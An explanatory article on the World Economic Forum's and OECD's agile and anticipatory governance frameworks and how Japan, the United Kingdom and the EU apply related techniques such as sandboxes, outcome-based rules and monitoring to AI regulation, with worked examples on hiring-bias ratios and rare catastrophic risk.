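# Agile and anticipatory governance: the World Economic Forum and OECD frameworks in AI policy

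## What the World Economic Forum and the OECD proposed

Agile governance is an approach to regulating new technology in which public authorities involve outside parties and make and revise rules in short cycles as evidence about the technology comes in. Anticipatory governance is a related approach in which authorities look ahead for a technology's likely effects and act on its direction before those effects become fixed. The World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have set out both approaches in a series of documents since 2018. The documents concern technology in general, from drones to gene editing, but governments now use their vocabulary when deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

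### The pacing problem

Both bodies start from what they call the "pacing problem", which is that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a guide to techniques for regulators (hereafter the 2020 toolkit), describes the problem in full. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for simultaneous breakthroughs in digital, biological and physical technology. The Forum says outdated rules keep useful products off the market and leave citizens with obsolete protections. It cites a UK study in which 92% of the businesses surveyed expected to lose revenue if regulators fell behind disruptive change over the following two to three years. This figure measures firms' fears, not the harm late rules had done to the public.

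Besides the problem of speed, the Forum identifies a "coordination problem", where the effects of an innovation fall partly outside any one regulator's sector or territory, and a "responsibility problem", where so many actors contribute to a product that regulators struggle to decide who should manage its risks. The background section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) (hereafter the Recommendation) has a similar list, with enforcement as a separate heading. Faster rulemaking does little to solve the coordination and responsibility problems, so both bodies devote much of their advice to cooperation between authorities.

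The Forum declared in the 2020 toolkit that the era of "regulate-and-forget" had passed and that governments needed to "adapt-and-learn". The following year, the OECD drew the same contrast in its *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (hereafter the Practical Guidance), a longer document that advises governments on carrying out the Recommendation. Under the older approach, officials assess a proposal, consult on it, pass it and evaluate it much later, if at all. The OECD wants these steps to overlap and inform one another, on shorter timetables and with reviews written into the rules. It acknowledges that more frequent analysis may sometimes be less thorough, and says earlier reviews have to make up for that.

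### Who is speaking, and with what force

The two bodies have different standing. Elmi and Davis described the Forum as an organisation for public-private cooperation when they announced its agile governance initiative in *How governance is changing in the 4IR*. The Forum cannot make law, and its white papers and toolkits are advice.

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries. Its Decisions bind members, but its Recommendations carry only a political commitment. Non-members can also adhere to Recommendations, and the OECD expects all adhering countries to do their best to put them into practice. According to the OECD's *Public consultation on the draft recommendation for agile regulatory governance*, the text was to form the basis for OECD reviews of countries and for performance indicators. A government that ignores the Recommendation therefore faces, at most,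 an unfavourable comparison with its peers.

### The 2018 white paper

The World Economic Forum's formal definition comes from its white paper *Agile Governance* (2018), hereafter the 2018 white paper. The Forum's website gives the publication date as 24 April 2018. Forum staff have also dated it January 2018, and Ommundsen (2025), in *How a new platform is future-proofing governance for the intelligent age*, misdates it to 2020.

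The white paper defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and its definition assumes that governments increasingly share policymaking with other parties. *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, by Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, also quotes a second sentence, which adds a continual readiness to navigate change, to embrace it "proactively or reactively" and to learn from it, while contributing to "actual or perceived end-user value". This definition is wide enough to cover a government that waits for events and then responds quickly, as well as one that looks ahead. The phrase about end users also fits regulation awkwardly, because regulation often exists to protect people who never use the product.

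The white paper recommends that governments use systems thinking and design thinking, meaning that officials should study how the parts of a problem interact and try out early versions of a policy before committing to it. URENIO's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a summary by a Greek research unit, lists policy labs and regulatory sandboxes (supervised, time-limited schemes for testing products) as the main tools. LATR Lab's *Agile Governance*, another summary, adds crowdsourced policymaking and data sharing between the public and private sectors. It also lists ways the white paper suggests bodies outside government could take part, including industry self-regulation and ethical principles written by technology leaders.

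*How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* (Broekaert and Espinel, 2018), a Forum article of the same period, gives a clearer picture of how those outside roles might fit together by matching the instrument to the maturity of the technology. Where a technology is too new for any standard, industry leaders can commit to ethical principles, such as the Asilomar AI principles. Where several private standards bodies exist, governments can act as "super-regulators" that authorise these bodies and evaluate whether they meet regulatory targets. Where government writes the rules itself, it should concentrate on purpose and performance. For example, Rwanda worked with the Forum and adopted drone rules that take account of a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications. Espinel was then head of BSA, a trade association of software companies.

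The Forum presented all of this as an addition to ordinary lawmaking. In an article, it described agile governance as "a valuable complement to the more traditional sort", provided that everyone involved respects the role of government, because governments answer to society at large while other participants answer only to a part of it (World Economic Forum, 2019). The same article includes a complaint that companies had misused sandboxes as marketing tools.

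### What came from software and what did not

The word "agile" comes from software development. *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), written by seventeen programmers, sets out four values, each of which ranks one thing over another. In its 2020 toolkit, the World Economic Forum attributes four preferences to agile technology development in the private sector, but its list differs from the manifesto's.

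| Preference in the 2020 toolkit | Closest value in the 2001 Manifesto | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to change over following a plan | Responding to change over following a plan | Nothing |
| Outcomes over rules | Working software over comprehensive documentation | Rules take the place of a project's own paperwork |
| Wider participation over control | Customer collaboration over contract negotiation | A broad set of participants takes the place of the customer, and control that of the contract |
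| Self-organization over centralized governance | None | New to the list of values |
| None | Individuals and interactions over processes and tools | Dropped |

Only one of the toolkit's preferences carries over intact from the Manifesto. Two others are recognisably adapted from it, and self-organization comes from one of the twelve principles that accompany it, which Scaled Agile Framework's *Agile Manifesto Principles* (2019) reproduces. That principle holds that the best designs emerge from self-organizing teams. It concerns how a group of programmers arranges its work, but in the toolkit it has become a preference about who governs.

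The toolkit's wording goes back to the Forum itself. According to Mergenthaler and colleagues, the Forum's Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society, chaired by Espinel, adapted the Manifesto in "A Call for Agile Governance Principles", published in 2015. "Outcomes over rules" is thus a Forum council's proposal about government, and the software industry's record with agile methods is weak evidence for it, because a programming team that cuts back on documentation mostly bears the consequences itself, together with its client, while the consequences of a regulator cutting back on rules may fall on people with no part in the arrangement.

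Beck and colleagues also wrote that the items on the right of each pair have value, though less than those on the left. The toolkit's sentence lacks this qualification, but the Forum does something comparable at greater length by treating openness, proportionality and fairness as foundations that every agile technique must rest on. The toolkit covers seven approaches, from anticipatory regulation to international cooperation. The Forum states that the toolkit is "not a good-practice guide", because in many cases too little was known about the initiatives' effects to recommend them definitively.

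Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom announced the Agile Nations Charter in December 2020, on the day the Forum published the toolkit. Design and Build UK's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech* traces the agreement to the Forum's project on agile regulation. The signatories agreed to help innovators find their way through each country's rules, test ideas with regulators and expand across the seven markets. Callanan and Dušek, in *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty*, report that ten joint projects began in the first year, with the Forum and the OECD as observers and supporters. Callanan was a minister in the UK government, which then chaired the network, so this is the organisers' own account, and it includes no results from the projects.

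### The Recommendation

The OECD approached the subject partly through the Forum's vocabulary. In November 2019 its Regulatory Policy Committee considered a concept note on "Effective rulemaking in the Fourth Industrial Revolution", and delegates called for a set of principles. They discussed a first draft in April 2021, and a public consultation closed that July. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 6 October 2021. The Recommendation's operative text has four parts.

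**Assessment tools (part II).** Governments should assess rules more iteratively and flexibly. They should involve the public early and throughout, including citizens, small innovative firms and start-ups, and draw on evidence and regulatory approaches from abroad.

**Cooperation (part III).** Departments, regulators and levels of government should work together more closely, and so should countries. The OECD's Practical Guidance explains that without international cooperation, companies can choose the most lenient jurisdiction and governments can fall into a "race to the bottom".

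Part IV, on governance frameworks, covers most of what people now associate with agile regulation. The OECD recommends horizon scanning and scenario analysis, rules that focus on outcomes, and experiments under a regulator's supervision. It also recommends non-binding instruments, such as voluntary standards, but only if governments can monitor the outcomes.

**Enforcement (part V).** Regulators should use data to identify and manage risks, legislators should consider enforcement while a law is still a proposal, and investigating authorities should cooperate across borders where feasible. The stated aims are to promote compliance, help innovators and "uphold public protection".

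*Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (2021), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, interprets the Recommendation as a signal that the OECD values regulation focused on promoting innovation. The Recommendation's title and several of its clauses support this reading, but its preamble is more guarded. There, the OECD describes innovation as "not an end in itself" and ties agile regulation to fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law.

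Two other passages of the preamble are important for AI. In the first, the OECD lists low-probability, high-impact events among the risks that call for a more agile and forward-looking approach. The operative parts contain nothing specific to such events, though horizon scanning in part IV and risk assessment in part V come closest. This gap matters because governments adapt and learn largely from what has already happened, and a rare disaster may provide no lessons until it is too late to use them, so governments have to rely mainly on looking ahead to manage these risks.

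The second passage acknowledges that greater flexibility may give officials more discretion, leaving them to settle trade-offs case by case. In the Practical Guidance, the OECD says that predictability, legal protection and stability may suffer. The preamble proposes to address this by earning public acceptance through evidence, continuous engagement and close monitoring of outcomes. The Practical Guidance adds a harder requirement, that the relevant bodies have sufficient investigative power.

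### Anticipating and adapting

Three years later the OECD approached the same territory from the side of science policy. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) (hereafter the 2024 Framework) is a policy paper, so it lacks even the political commitment that attaches to a Recommendation, although the OECD suggests that it might guide future legal instruments. It has five elements:

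1. *Guiding values.* Governments and innovators decide which values a technology should serve, such as human rights, safety or sustainability, and apply them from the setting of research agendas onwards.
2. *Strategic intelligence.* Officials scan for early signs of important technologies, diagnose how far each one raises policy concerns and is ripe for intervention, and then appraise its possible futures with experts and the public.
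3. *Stakeholder engagement.* Society takes part early, with care that vocal vested interests do not dominate.
4. *Agile regulation.* Regulators assess rules iteratively, run supervised experiments, and use outcome-based and non-binding approaches.
5. *International cooperation.* Countries build shared evidence, principles and technical standards.

Agile regulation is one of five components in this framework, and the OECD refers back to the Recommendation for it. The broader aim is to move from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development. Much of that work takes place before there is any product to regulate, in research strategies, technology roadmaps and codes of scientific practice. The 2020 toolkit instead includes anticipatory regulation as one of its seven agile techniques. Usage also varies elsewhere. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) cites the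 UN Development Programme's "triple-A governance", in which anticipatory, agile and adaptive are three separate qualities.

Although the labels shift, anticipating and adapting are different activities, and a government can do either without the other. In an example from the 2020 toolkit, the UK Government Office for Science drew up four scenarios for how transport technology might interact with economic, social and environmental change up to 2040. Officials can test current policies against such scenarios, but the exercise itself does not change any rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, governments adapted without anticipating. They rushed through regulatory changes to permit telemedicine and drone delivery because, according to the World Economic Forum, disruption forced them to.

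Japan's rules for self-driving vehicles have elements of both. As Callanan and Dušek describe them, the government defines in advance the goals the vehicles must meet, grants exemptions so companies can run trials, and keeps revising the rules based on the results.

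## How an agile rule is meant to work

Japan's approach to self-driving vehicles combines techniques that the World Economic Forum and the OECD describe separately. A regulator following their advice would scan for emerging technologies, set an outcome and a way to measure it, issue non-binding guidance, supervise tests, monitor results, and then revise the rule or let it lapse. Both bodies attach safeguards to these steps, though some are much firmer than others.

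### Scanning ahead

Horizon scanning is the search for weak, early signs of technological change. *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 survey of regulatory policy, treats it as the basis for strategic foresight, which includes building scenarios, such as the UK's for transport. The OECD's Practical Guidance divides the work into four steps. Officials research which innovations to expect within a chosen period, check their findings with innovators, civil society and academics, pick out the high-impact cases where rules need to change, and feed the results into the assessment of new regulations.

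Foresight is expected to help regulators time their rules better. They face the "Collingridge dilemma", in which new rules meet little resistance while a technology is young and its effects are hard to know, but much more once the evidence has arrived. Foresight gives regulators some of that knowledge earlier. In the 2020 toolkit, the World Economic Forum warns that this should not become a rush to regulate, and it advises officials to consult beyond established firms so that they do not miss disruptive newcomers. The OECD reports that the UK's Regulatory Horizons Council judged most applications of quantum technology too immature for legislation. The council proposed scanning one to three years ahead for applications that developers could already demonstrate, and further ahead for the rest.

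### Setting an outcome

An outcome-based rule sets the result a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm, whereas a prescriptive rule specifies which actions the firm must or must not take. Rwanda's civil aviation authority took the outcome-based approach to drones by setting acceptable levels of risk and requiring manufacturers and operators to show how they would meet them.

A rule that sets an outcome can survive a change of technology that would make a rule tied to one method out of date. The World Economic Forum also expects firms under such rules to find cheaper ways to comply and to think about a rule's purpose instead of following a checklist. King, Cohen and colleagues (2026) find in *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy* that public bodies increasingly set the objectives, while private actors choose the means and carry out much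 of the regulation under public oversight.

The Forum notes that under outcome-based rules, firms may lack the skill or the motive to work out what the outcome requires, and regulators may struggle to tell whether firms have achieved it. It therefore accepts that prescriptive rules may be preferable in stable settings where every firm has to take the same steps. The OECD would limit prescriptive rules to cases where they are necessary, "notably to provide legal certainty". As its main safeguard for outcome-based rules, it says governments should define and regularly review performance indicators that match the policy's aims.

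The OECD's advice on where to use outcome-based rules is harder to follow. The Practical Guidance suggests that they can work better in new policy areas where evidence is limited. *Regulating for the future* observes that governments mostly use them where targets are easy to set and monitor, such as cost, reliability or safety, and that their effectiveness for digital technologies needs more research. A regulator facing a new technology often has no settled measure of the harm it is worried about, and without one it cannot enforce an outcome-based rule with any confidence.

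### Guidance without legal force

Outcome-based rules also leave firms unsure whether they have done enough, so cautious firms may do too much and bold ones too little. Non-binding standards, codes or guidelines can fill in the detail, and officials can update them faster than legislation. The World Economic Forum describes a sequence in which these guide a technology while it develops, and governments write binding regulation once it is fully mature.

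The OECD attaches its strictest conditions to non-binding approaches. Its Recommendation requires that governments be able to monitor the outcomes. The Practical Guidance adds that such approaches "should not become a default option" and that governments should base the choice on evidence and explain it from the outset. Voluntary standards and codes also require that business and government interests align sufficiently and that all innovators, including small firms, compete on equal terms. Governments should understand exactly why firms would take part, review the codes regularly and openly, and define credible sanctions for misconduct.

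The OECD and the World Economic Forum both suggest ways to press firms to follow voluntary codes. The OECD recommends backing voluntary standards with liability law, so that a firm may still be held responsible for damage it causes. The World Economic Forum says governments may need to credibly threaten regulation where firms have an economic motive to behave badly. Without such pressure, a firm can leave a code, as X did in May 2023 when it withdrew from the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation. The OECD cites this case in a passage on industry-led schemes that left the public poorly protected.

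Only the monitoring condition appears in the text that governments formally endorse. The others are in the Practical Guidance, which the OECD's Regulatory Policy Committee can modify without a new decision by the Council.

### Supervised tests

Definitions of a regulatory sandbox vary. In the glossary to the Practical Guidance, the OECD defines it as a limited waiver or flexibility that lets firms test new business models under reduced requirements. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, a report on a 2025 webinar, also covers schemes that mainly help firms understand and meet their obligations. The World Economic Forum avoids the term in its toolkit because some jurisdictions use it for advice services. The difference matters to the public because a waiver, unlike advice, suspends a legal protection.

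A regulator needs legal authority to grant a waiver, and this usually comes from an experimentation clause, a provision that permits temporary departures from a law so that officials can learn how the law should change. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), which the OECD developed in a project with Croatia's economy ministry, includes drafting advice. A clause should state:

- the purpose of the testing;
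- which authority decides, and whether it "must", "should" or "may" approve an application that qualifies;
- which provisions the authority can set aside, either by listing them or by opening up a whole act;
- what is too risky to test, how long a permission lasts (one sample text suggests two to five years) and how the authority can revoke it;
- who evaluates the results, preferably a body senior to the one that grants the permissions.

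Since nobody fully knows the risks before testing begins, the OECD advises regulators to start with narrow limits and relax them gradually if the product proves safer in practice. San Francisco did something similar with shared electric scooters. Its transport agency chose two companies from twelve applicants, capped the scooters at 625 for the first six months and raised the cap to 2,500 when the companies met certain criteria. It then wrote what it had learned about parking and complaints into later permits.

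Before a test starts, the regulator and the firm agree on what data the firm will supply, which incidents would stop the test and how it will end. Even if the test runs as planned, the regulator may still prohibit the product, approve it under existing rules, or approve it subject to changes in the product or the law. The OECD notes that sandboxes rarely lead to immediate new regulation, and that the changes that follow tend to be to guidance.

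The safeguards deal mostly with favouritism. According to the OECD, an exemption should address a well-defined regulatory gap and be time-limited. Authorities should analyse the reasons for it, select firms by a fair process and protect citizens and the environment. They should also reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. An independent body could oversee the exemptions, for example. Capture is a risk because sandbox staff work closely with a few firms whose success also reflects on the scheme. The World Economic Forum reports that many regulators therefore keep enforcement separate from experiments.

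The OECD's Sandbox Toolkit also tells regulators not to open a sandbox if they lack legal authority or wide support, if the technology and the timetable for new rules do not match, or if the benefits do not justify the risks and costs. Regulators should also ask whether regulation is what holds innovators back, and whether better advice would solve the problem without a live experiment.

### Monitoring, revision and expiry

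The OECD advises governments to decide what information they will need to monitor a regulation, and who is responsible for it, while the regulation is still a proposal. Regulators can then send inspectors where a breach is most likely or would do the most damage. The World Economic Forum cautions that poor data can lead regulators to target firms unfairly, and stresses transparent methods and explainable results.

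The results should inform a decision about the rule itself. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule, and a sunset clause ends it unless lawmakers renew it. Either can take effect on a set date or after a specified event, such as the rule failing to achieve its intended outcome. A set date gives firms some certainty but may leave a bad rule in force for years. The Forum considers these clauses especially useful for prescriptive rules, and cites a Deloitte analysis that found 67% of sections in the US Code of Federal Regulations had never changed. Some of those sections may need no change, so the figure is only a rough sign of neglect.

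When a rule has a review clause, the OECD also recommends systematic oversight and quality control of the reviews. The Recommendation has its own review clause, which gave the committee until October 2026 to report on the text's continued relevance. The clause also requires further reports at least every ten years.

When a sunset clause ends a temporary exemption, the public regains its protection because the ordinary rule applies again. A sunset clause on a protective rule has the opposite effect, and the protection can lapse simply because the legislature was too busy to renew it.

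### An illustration: screening job applicants

Suppose a government wants to prevent discrimination by AI systems that screen job applicants, a risk the OECD mentions in *Regulating for the future*. A prescriptive rule might require employers to remove names, photographs and dates of birth before the system scores an application. An outcome-based rule might require each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and leave the method to the employer.

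An employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its system selects 200 people from group A (20%) and 150 from group B (15%). The ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75, so the system fails. The employer might have followed the prescriptive rule and still produced this gap, because a postcode or a school's name can reveal much of what a deleted name would have.

The prescriptive rule is much easier to check, however. An inspector only has to see whether the employer removed the listed details. Under the outcome-based rule, someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The software's developer may never see who applied, so the employer would have to keep the records and let the regulator inspect them. Group membership is sensitive information, and some applicants will refuse to give it. The employer would have to store it separately from the application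 so that the system cannot use it.

The rule also needs two kinds of trigger. A ratio below 0.80 would start an inquiry into one employer's system. A review of the rule itself might start after three years, or sooner if upheld complaints of discrimination rose while employers continued to report passing ratios. That pattern would suggest that the indicator no longer tracks the outcome, and the arithmetic shows how this could happen:

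| What the employer does | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Selects ten more people from group B | 200 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Selects thirteen fewer people from group A | 187 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Discourages 100 unsuccessful applicants in group B from applying | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 900 | 0.83 |

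All three changes bring the employer into compliance, but only selecting more people from group B helps anyone in that group. A system that picked applicants by lottery would almost always pass too, but would be useless for choosing staff. The ratio is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If the employer selects four of 20 applicants from one group and three of 20 from the other, the ratio is again 0.75, but selecting one more person from the second group would make the employer pass. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap in selection rates would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. A regulator would therefore need a minimum sample size and a second indicator, such as how well the selected candidates from each group perform, and would have to revise both as employers adapted.

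### Rare and severe harm

Hiring suits an adaptive rule because a hiring system makes thousands of decisions, its errors show up in the data within months, and the employer can correct many of them. Rare disasters don't provide such frequent evidence, so a regulator can learn little about them by waiting.

Suppose a regulator watches 20 AI systems for a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophic accident that year. If the risks are independent, the probability of no accident is 0.999 to the 20th power, or about 98%. If each system's risk is instead 1 in 100, the probability is still about 82%. A regulator who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely would be only about 55% confident in the lower one after a year without accidents.

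More observation reduces the uncertainty only slowly. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100, the regulator would need about 300 accident-free system-years, or 15 years of watching 20 systems. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 150 years of watching the same number. The systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but the pacing problem that motivates agile governance arises because they change.

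The assumption of independence is also generous. If many products rely on the same underlying model, one flaw could affect them all, and 20 uneventful records would then provide little more evidence than one. Finance offers a precedent for connected risks. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, the legal scholar Philipp Paech compares digital regulators with financial supervisors before the 2008 crisis, when risk spread through networks and supervisors knew less than the firms they oversaw. He concludes that governing the digital transformation will take resources on the scale of the financial reforms that followed the crisis. The LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026) summarises the paper.

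For harms of this kind, duties have to apply before anything goes wrong, because damages paid afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe and may exceed what the firm owns. A government could require tests in contained settings before release, limit where a system may operate, and give the regulator power to halt it. It could also make firms report near misses, which are more common than accidents and so provide evidence sooner. Some of these duties would be prescriptive, but an outcome-based rule can also work if firms have to demonstrate the outcome in advance, as with the risk thresholds for Rwanda's drones.

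Both bodies leave room for duties imposed in advance. The OECD allows prescriptive rules where necessary, although it singles out legal certainty, not the severity of the harm, as the reason. The World Economic Forum notes that some medical and vehicle trials need virtual or controlled testing first, and that regulators must decide how much evidence to demand before a real-world trial. The OECD's Sandbox Toolkit tells regulators to define the highest level of risk they will accept and to screen out tests that involve significant risks. But neither the Recommendation nor the Practical Guidance specifies a level of potential harm at which duties in advance become obligatory, so each government decides.

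Some of the general advice would also mislead a regulator in these cases. Relaxing the limits on a test as it proves safe works only if the test would probably have revealed a dangerous product by then. The OECD's *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech* argues for revising rules as technologies mature, because trying to write perfect legislation at the start slows both innovation and regulation. This is reasonable where early mistakes are visible and easy to correct. For a technology that could cause a disaster while it is still immature, regulators would have to reverse the Forum's sequence of voluntary guidance first and binding regulation later. They would impose binding duties at the start and relax them only when evidence from contained tests supports it.

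## How the frameworks are used in AI policy

Japan and the United Kingdom have followed the Forum's sequence for AI, with voluntary guidance first and binding rules later, if at all. The European Union passed a binding law that includes agile techniques. All three use techniques recommended in the Forum's and the OECD's agile governance texts, but none based its AI policy directly on those texts. The Forum and the OECD have also applied their own ideas to AI, in general terms.

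### The OECD: a map of existing work

*Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), applies the five elements of the 2024 Framework to AI and cites both the Framework and the Recommendation. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the paper, which is not binding, in December 2024.

Most of the paper describes projects that the OECD already runs. For guiding values, it points to the OECD AI Principles, a separate Recommendation from 2019, updated in May 2024. For strategic intelligence, it describes an expert group on AI futures, which identified 21 potential benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 possible policy responses. It also describes the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of harm from AI. The paper acknowledges that the monitor, which relies only on the media, probably gives an incomplete and unrepresentative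 picture. It reports plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Until then, a government that used the monitor to decide when to review a rule would be reacting partly to what journalists choose to cover.

The chapter on agile governance covers sandboxes, technical standards and company due diligence. Perset and colleagues describe sandboxes as schemes that typically last about six months and waive certain legal provisions, but their own examples are closer to supervised advice than to a waiver. Norway's data protection authority runs its sandbox to promote good practice with personal data, and Spain set one up to help firms prepare for the EU's AI Act. On standards, Perset and colleagues note that compliance may depend on measures of explainability, privacy or safety that do not yet exist or that experts have not agreed on.

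Voluntary standards on due diligence can gain force without legislation. The London Bullion Market Association and exchanges in Dubai, Istanbul and India require gold traders to show that they follow OECD standards on responsible business. In AI, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2023 that it would ask companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability and risk management in line with OECD texts. Investors can sell their shares or vote against a board, but they have no duty to protect non-shareholders harmed by a company's products.

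The paper recommends few rules. It advises governments to agree on values, combine monitoring with foresight, and involve the public while it can still influence decisions. The closest it comes to a regulatory programme is the expert group's list of priorities, which includes clearer liability for harm, limits on "red line" uses, disclosure of key information, and risk management for high-risk systems. The paper presents these as potential solutions and doesn't specify which of them a government should enact, or at what level of risk.

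### The Forum: a platform and an argument

The Forum now works mainly through the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform (GRIP), which it runs with the government of the United Arab Emirates. It announced the launch on 4 July 2025 in *New Global Platform Launched to Reimagine Regulation in Age of Disruptive Tech* and promised three products within two years: a playbook for regulators, an index of how ready governments are to regulate new technology, and a hub where regulators and innovators can test solutions. Boston Consulting Group is the "knowledge partner". The Emirates have a competitive interest in the project. In the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Government and WEF sign partnership to launch and develop Global Regulatory Innovation Platform*, a minister says GRIP strengthens the country's position as a hub for businesses that want a "supportive and flexible regulatory environment".

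Ommundsen presents GRIP as a continuation of the 2018 white paper, but GRIP's first publication, the World Economic Forum's *The Regulatory Frontier* (2026), cites neither that paper nor the OECD in its endnotes. *The Regulatory Frontier* sets out five choices for regulators to make: which activities to cover, how to learn from evidence, how to admit new firms, whether to build shared infrastructure, and how to keep the law adaptable. It presents AI mostly as a reason for urgency. Its leading example is Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank built and runs. Its most relevant case for AI is Singapore's four-tier scheme for medical software, which has light requirements for wellness apps and rigorous testing for programs that analyse scans or guide treatment.

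The Forum also warns, more prominently than in its earlier documents, that constant rule changes create uncertainty and stall investment, so regulators should make clear what they will review, when and why. In November 2026 the platform's website featured this paper but not the playbook or the index, which are due in mid-2027.

In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, when AI systems adapt or interact with other systems, and that periodic audits miss them. They want continuous automated monitoring and safeguards that change with a system's behaviour. They also say governments should build national AI observatories and evaluation centres, match rules to levels of risk, and standardise incident reports, with legal protection for firms that disclose problems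 early.

The article uses "agile" differently from the 2018 white paper, where the term refers to policymakers revising rules. In the article, it refers to firms and supervisors monitoring systems, much of which could happen under a law that never changes. The two approaches are compatible, since monitoring supplies the evidence for revision, but a government could revise its rules and neglect monitoring. Banifatemi is also chief responsible AI officer at Cognizant, a technology company, and the article offers Cognizant's own monitoring framework as an example. The authors say that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays, but they give no figures.

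### Japan: a governance cycle without penalties

Japan has the most developed national theory of agile governance. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set it out in a series of reports that began with *Governance Innovation* in 2020. The second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), describes a cycle in which an organisation analyses its circumstances and risks, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, runs the system and evaluates the results. The organisation then redesigns the system if it falls short, and reconsiders the goals if circumstances have changed. METI intends companies as well as public authorities to work this way.

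METI published that report in July 2021, before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, so the Recommendation cannot have been its source. The connection with the two bodies is mainly institutional. METI helped establish the Forum's Japanese technology policy centre in 2018, and Japan was a founding member of the Agile Nations network.

The cycle reached AI policy through METI's guidance on putting AI principles into practice, and then through the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which METI and the communications ministry issued in April 2024. The guidelines are non-binding and cover companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business. They draw on the OECD AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced systems, and they call for companies to apply agile governance internally.

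The guidelines are outcome-based in a weaker sense than the OECD intends, because each company sets much of its own target within broad principles. Two companies could follow the cycle faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025. Most of its provisions give tasks to the state. The Act created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a national AI plan. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance to those responsible. The Act contains no fines for businesses, but privacy, copyright and other existing laws still apply to AI and carry their own penalties.

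The Act therefore meets part of what the OECD asks of governments that rely on voluntary rules. It gives the state a basis for finding out what is going wrong, but it lacks the "credible sanctions" described in the Practical Guidance, except where a company has also broken another law. Much depends on whether companies think they can safely ignore official guidance. Many Japanese companies have traditionally thought they could not, but foreign developers may disagree.

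### The United Kingdom: principles for existing regulators

The United Kingdom's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It asked regulators of data protection, finance, medicines and other fields to apply them within their existing powers, and proposed no new AI regulator or general AI law. Central government would scan for new risks, support sandboxes and adjust the approach as evidence came in.

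The white paper links its principles to the OECD AI Principles. It shares techniques and vocabulary with the Recommendation and the Forum's documents, though the UK may have influenced those documents in their use of sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the sandbox idea to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The UK's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016.

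The five principles do not bind companies. If a lender's AI system treats applicants unfairly, the lender faces a penalty only if it has also broken equality, data protection or financial law. The principles did not bind regulators either. The white paper anticipated a legal duty on them to have due regard to the principles, but the government held back from legislating in its February 2024 consultation response. It did accept that highly capable general-purpose systems would eventually need binding requirements because their risks cut across the remits of individual regulators, which is the coordination problem the Forum had identified in 2020.

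The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. It has since put more visible effort into experimentation. In October 2025 it proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test AI products while the government temporarily modified or disapplied particular rules. This would be a sandbox in the stronger sense. The OECD's advice on experimentation clauses covers the kind of new legal powers it would need.

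By December 2026 the United Kingdom had no general AI statute, so its policy still relied on sector regulators and existing law. Plans for legislation had changed several times over three years of consultation. Two successive governments had said the most capable systems would need binding requirements, but neither had imposed them.

### The European Union: sandboxes inside binding law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets requirements on accuracy, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Technical standards fill in the details, and the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. The Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system,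 as Perset and colleagues note. The Act's articles on sandboxes don't mention the Recommendation or the Forum, though they share their aim of learning through supervised tests.

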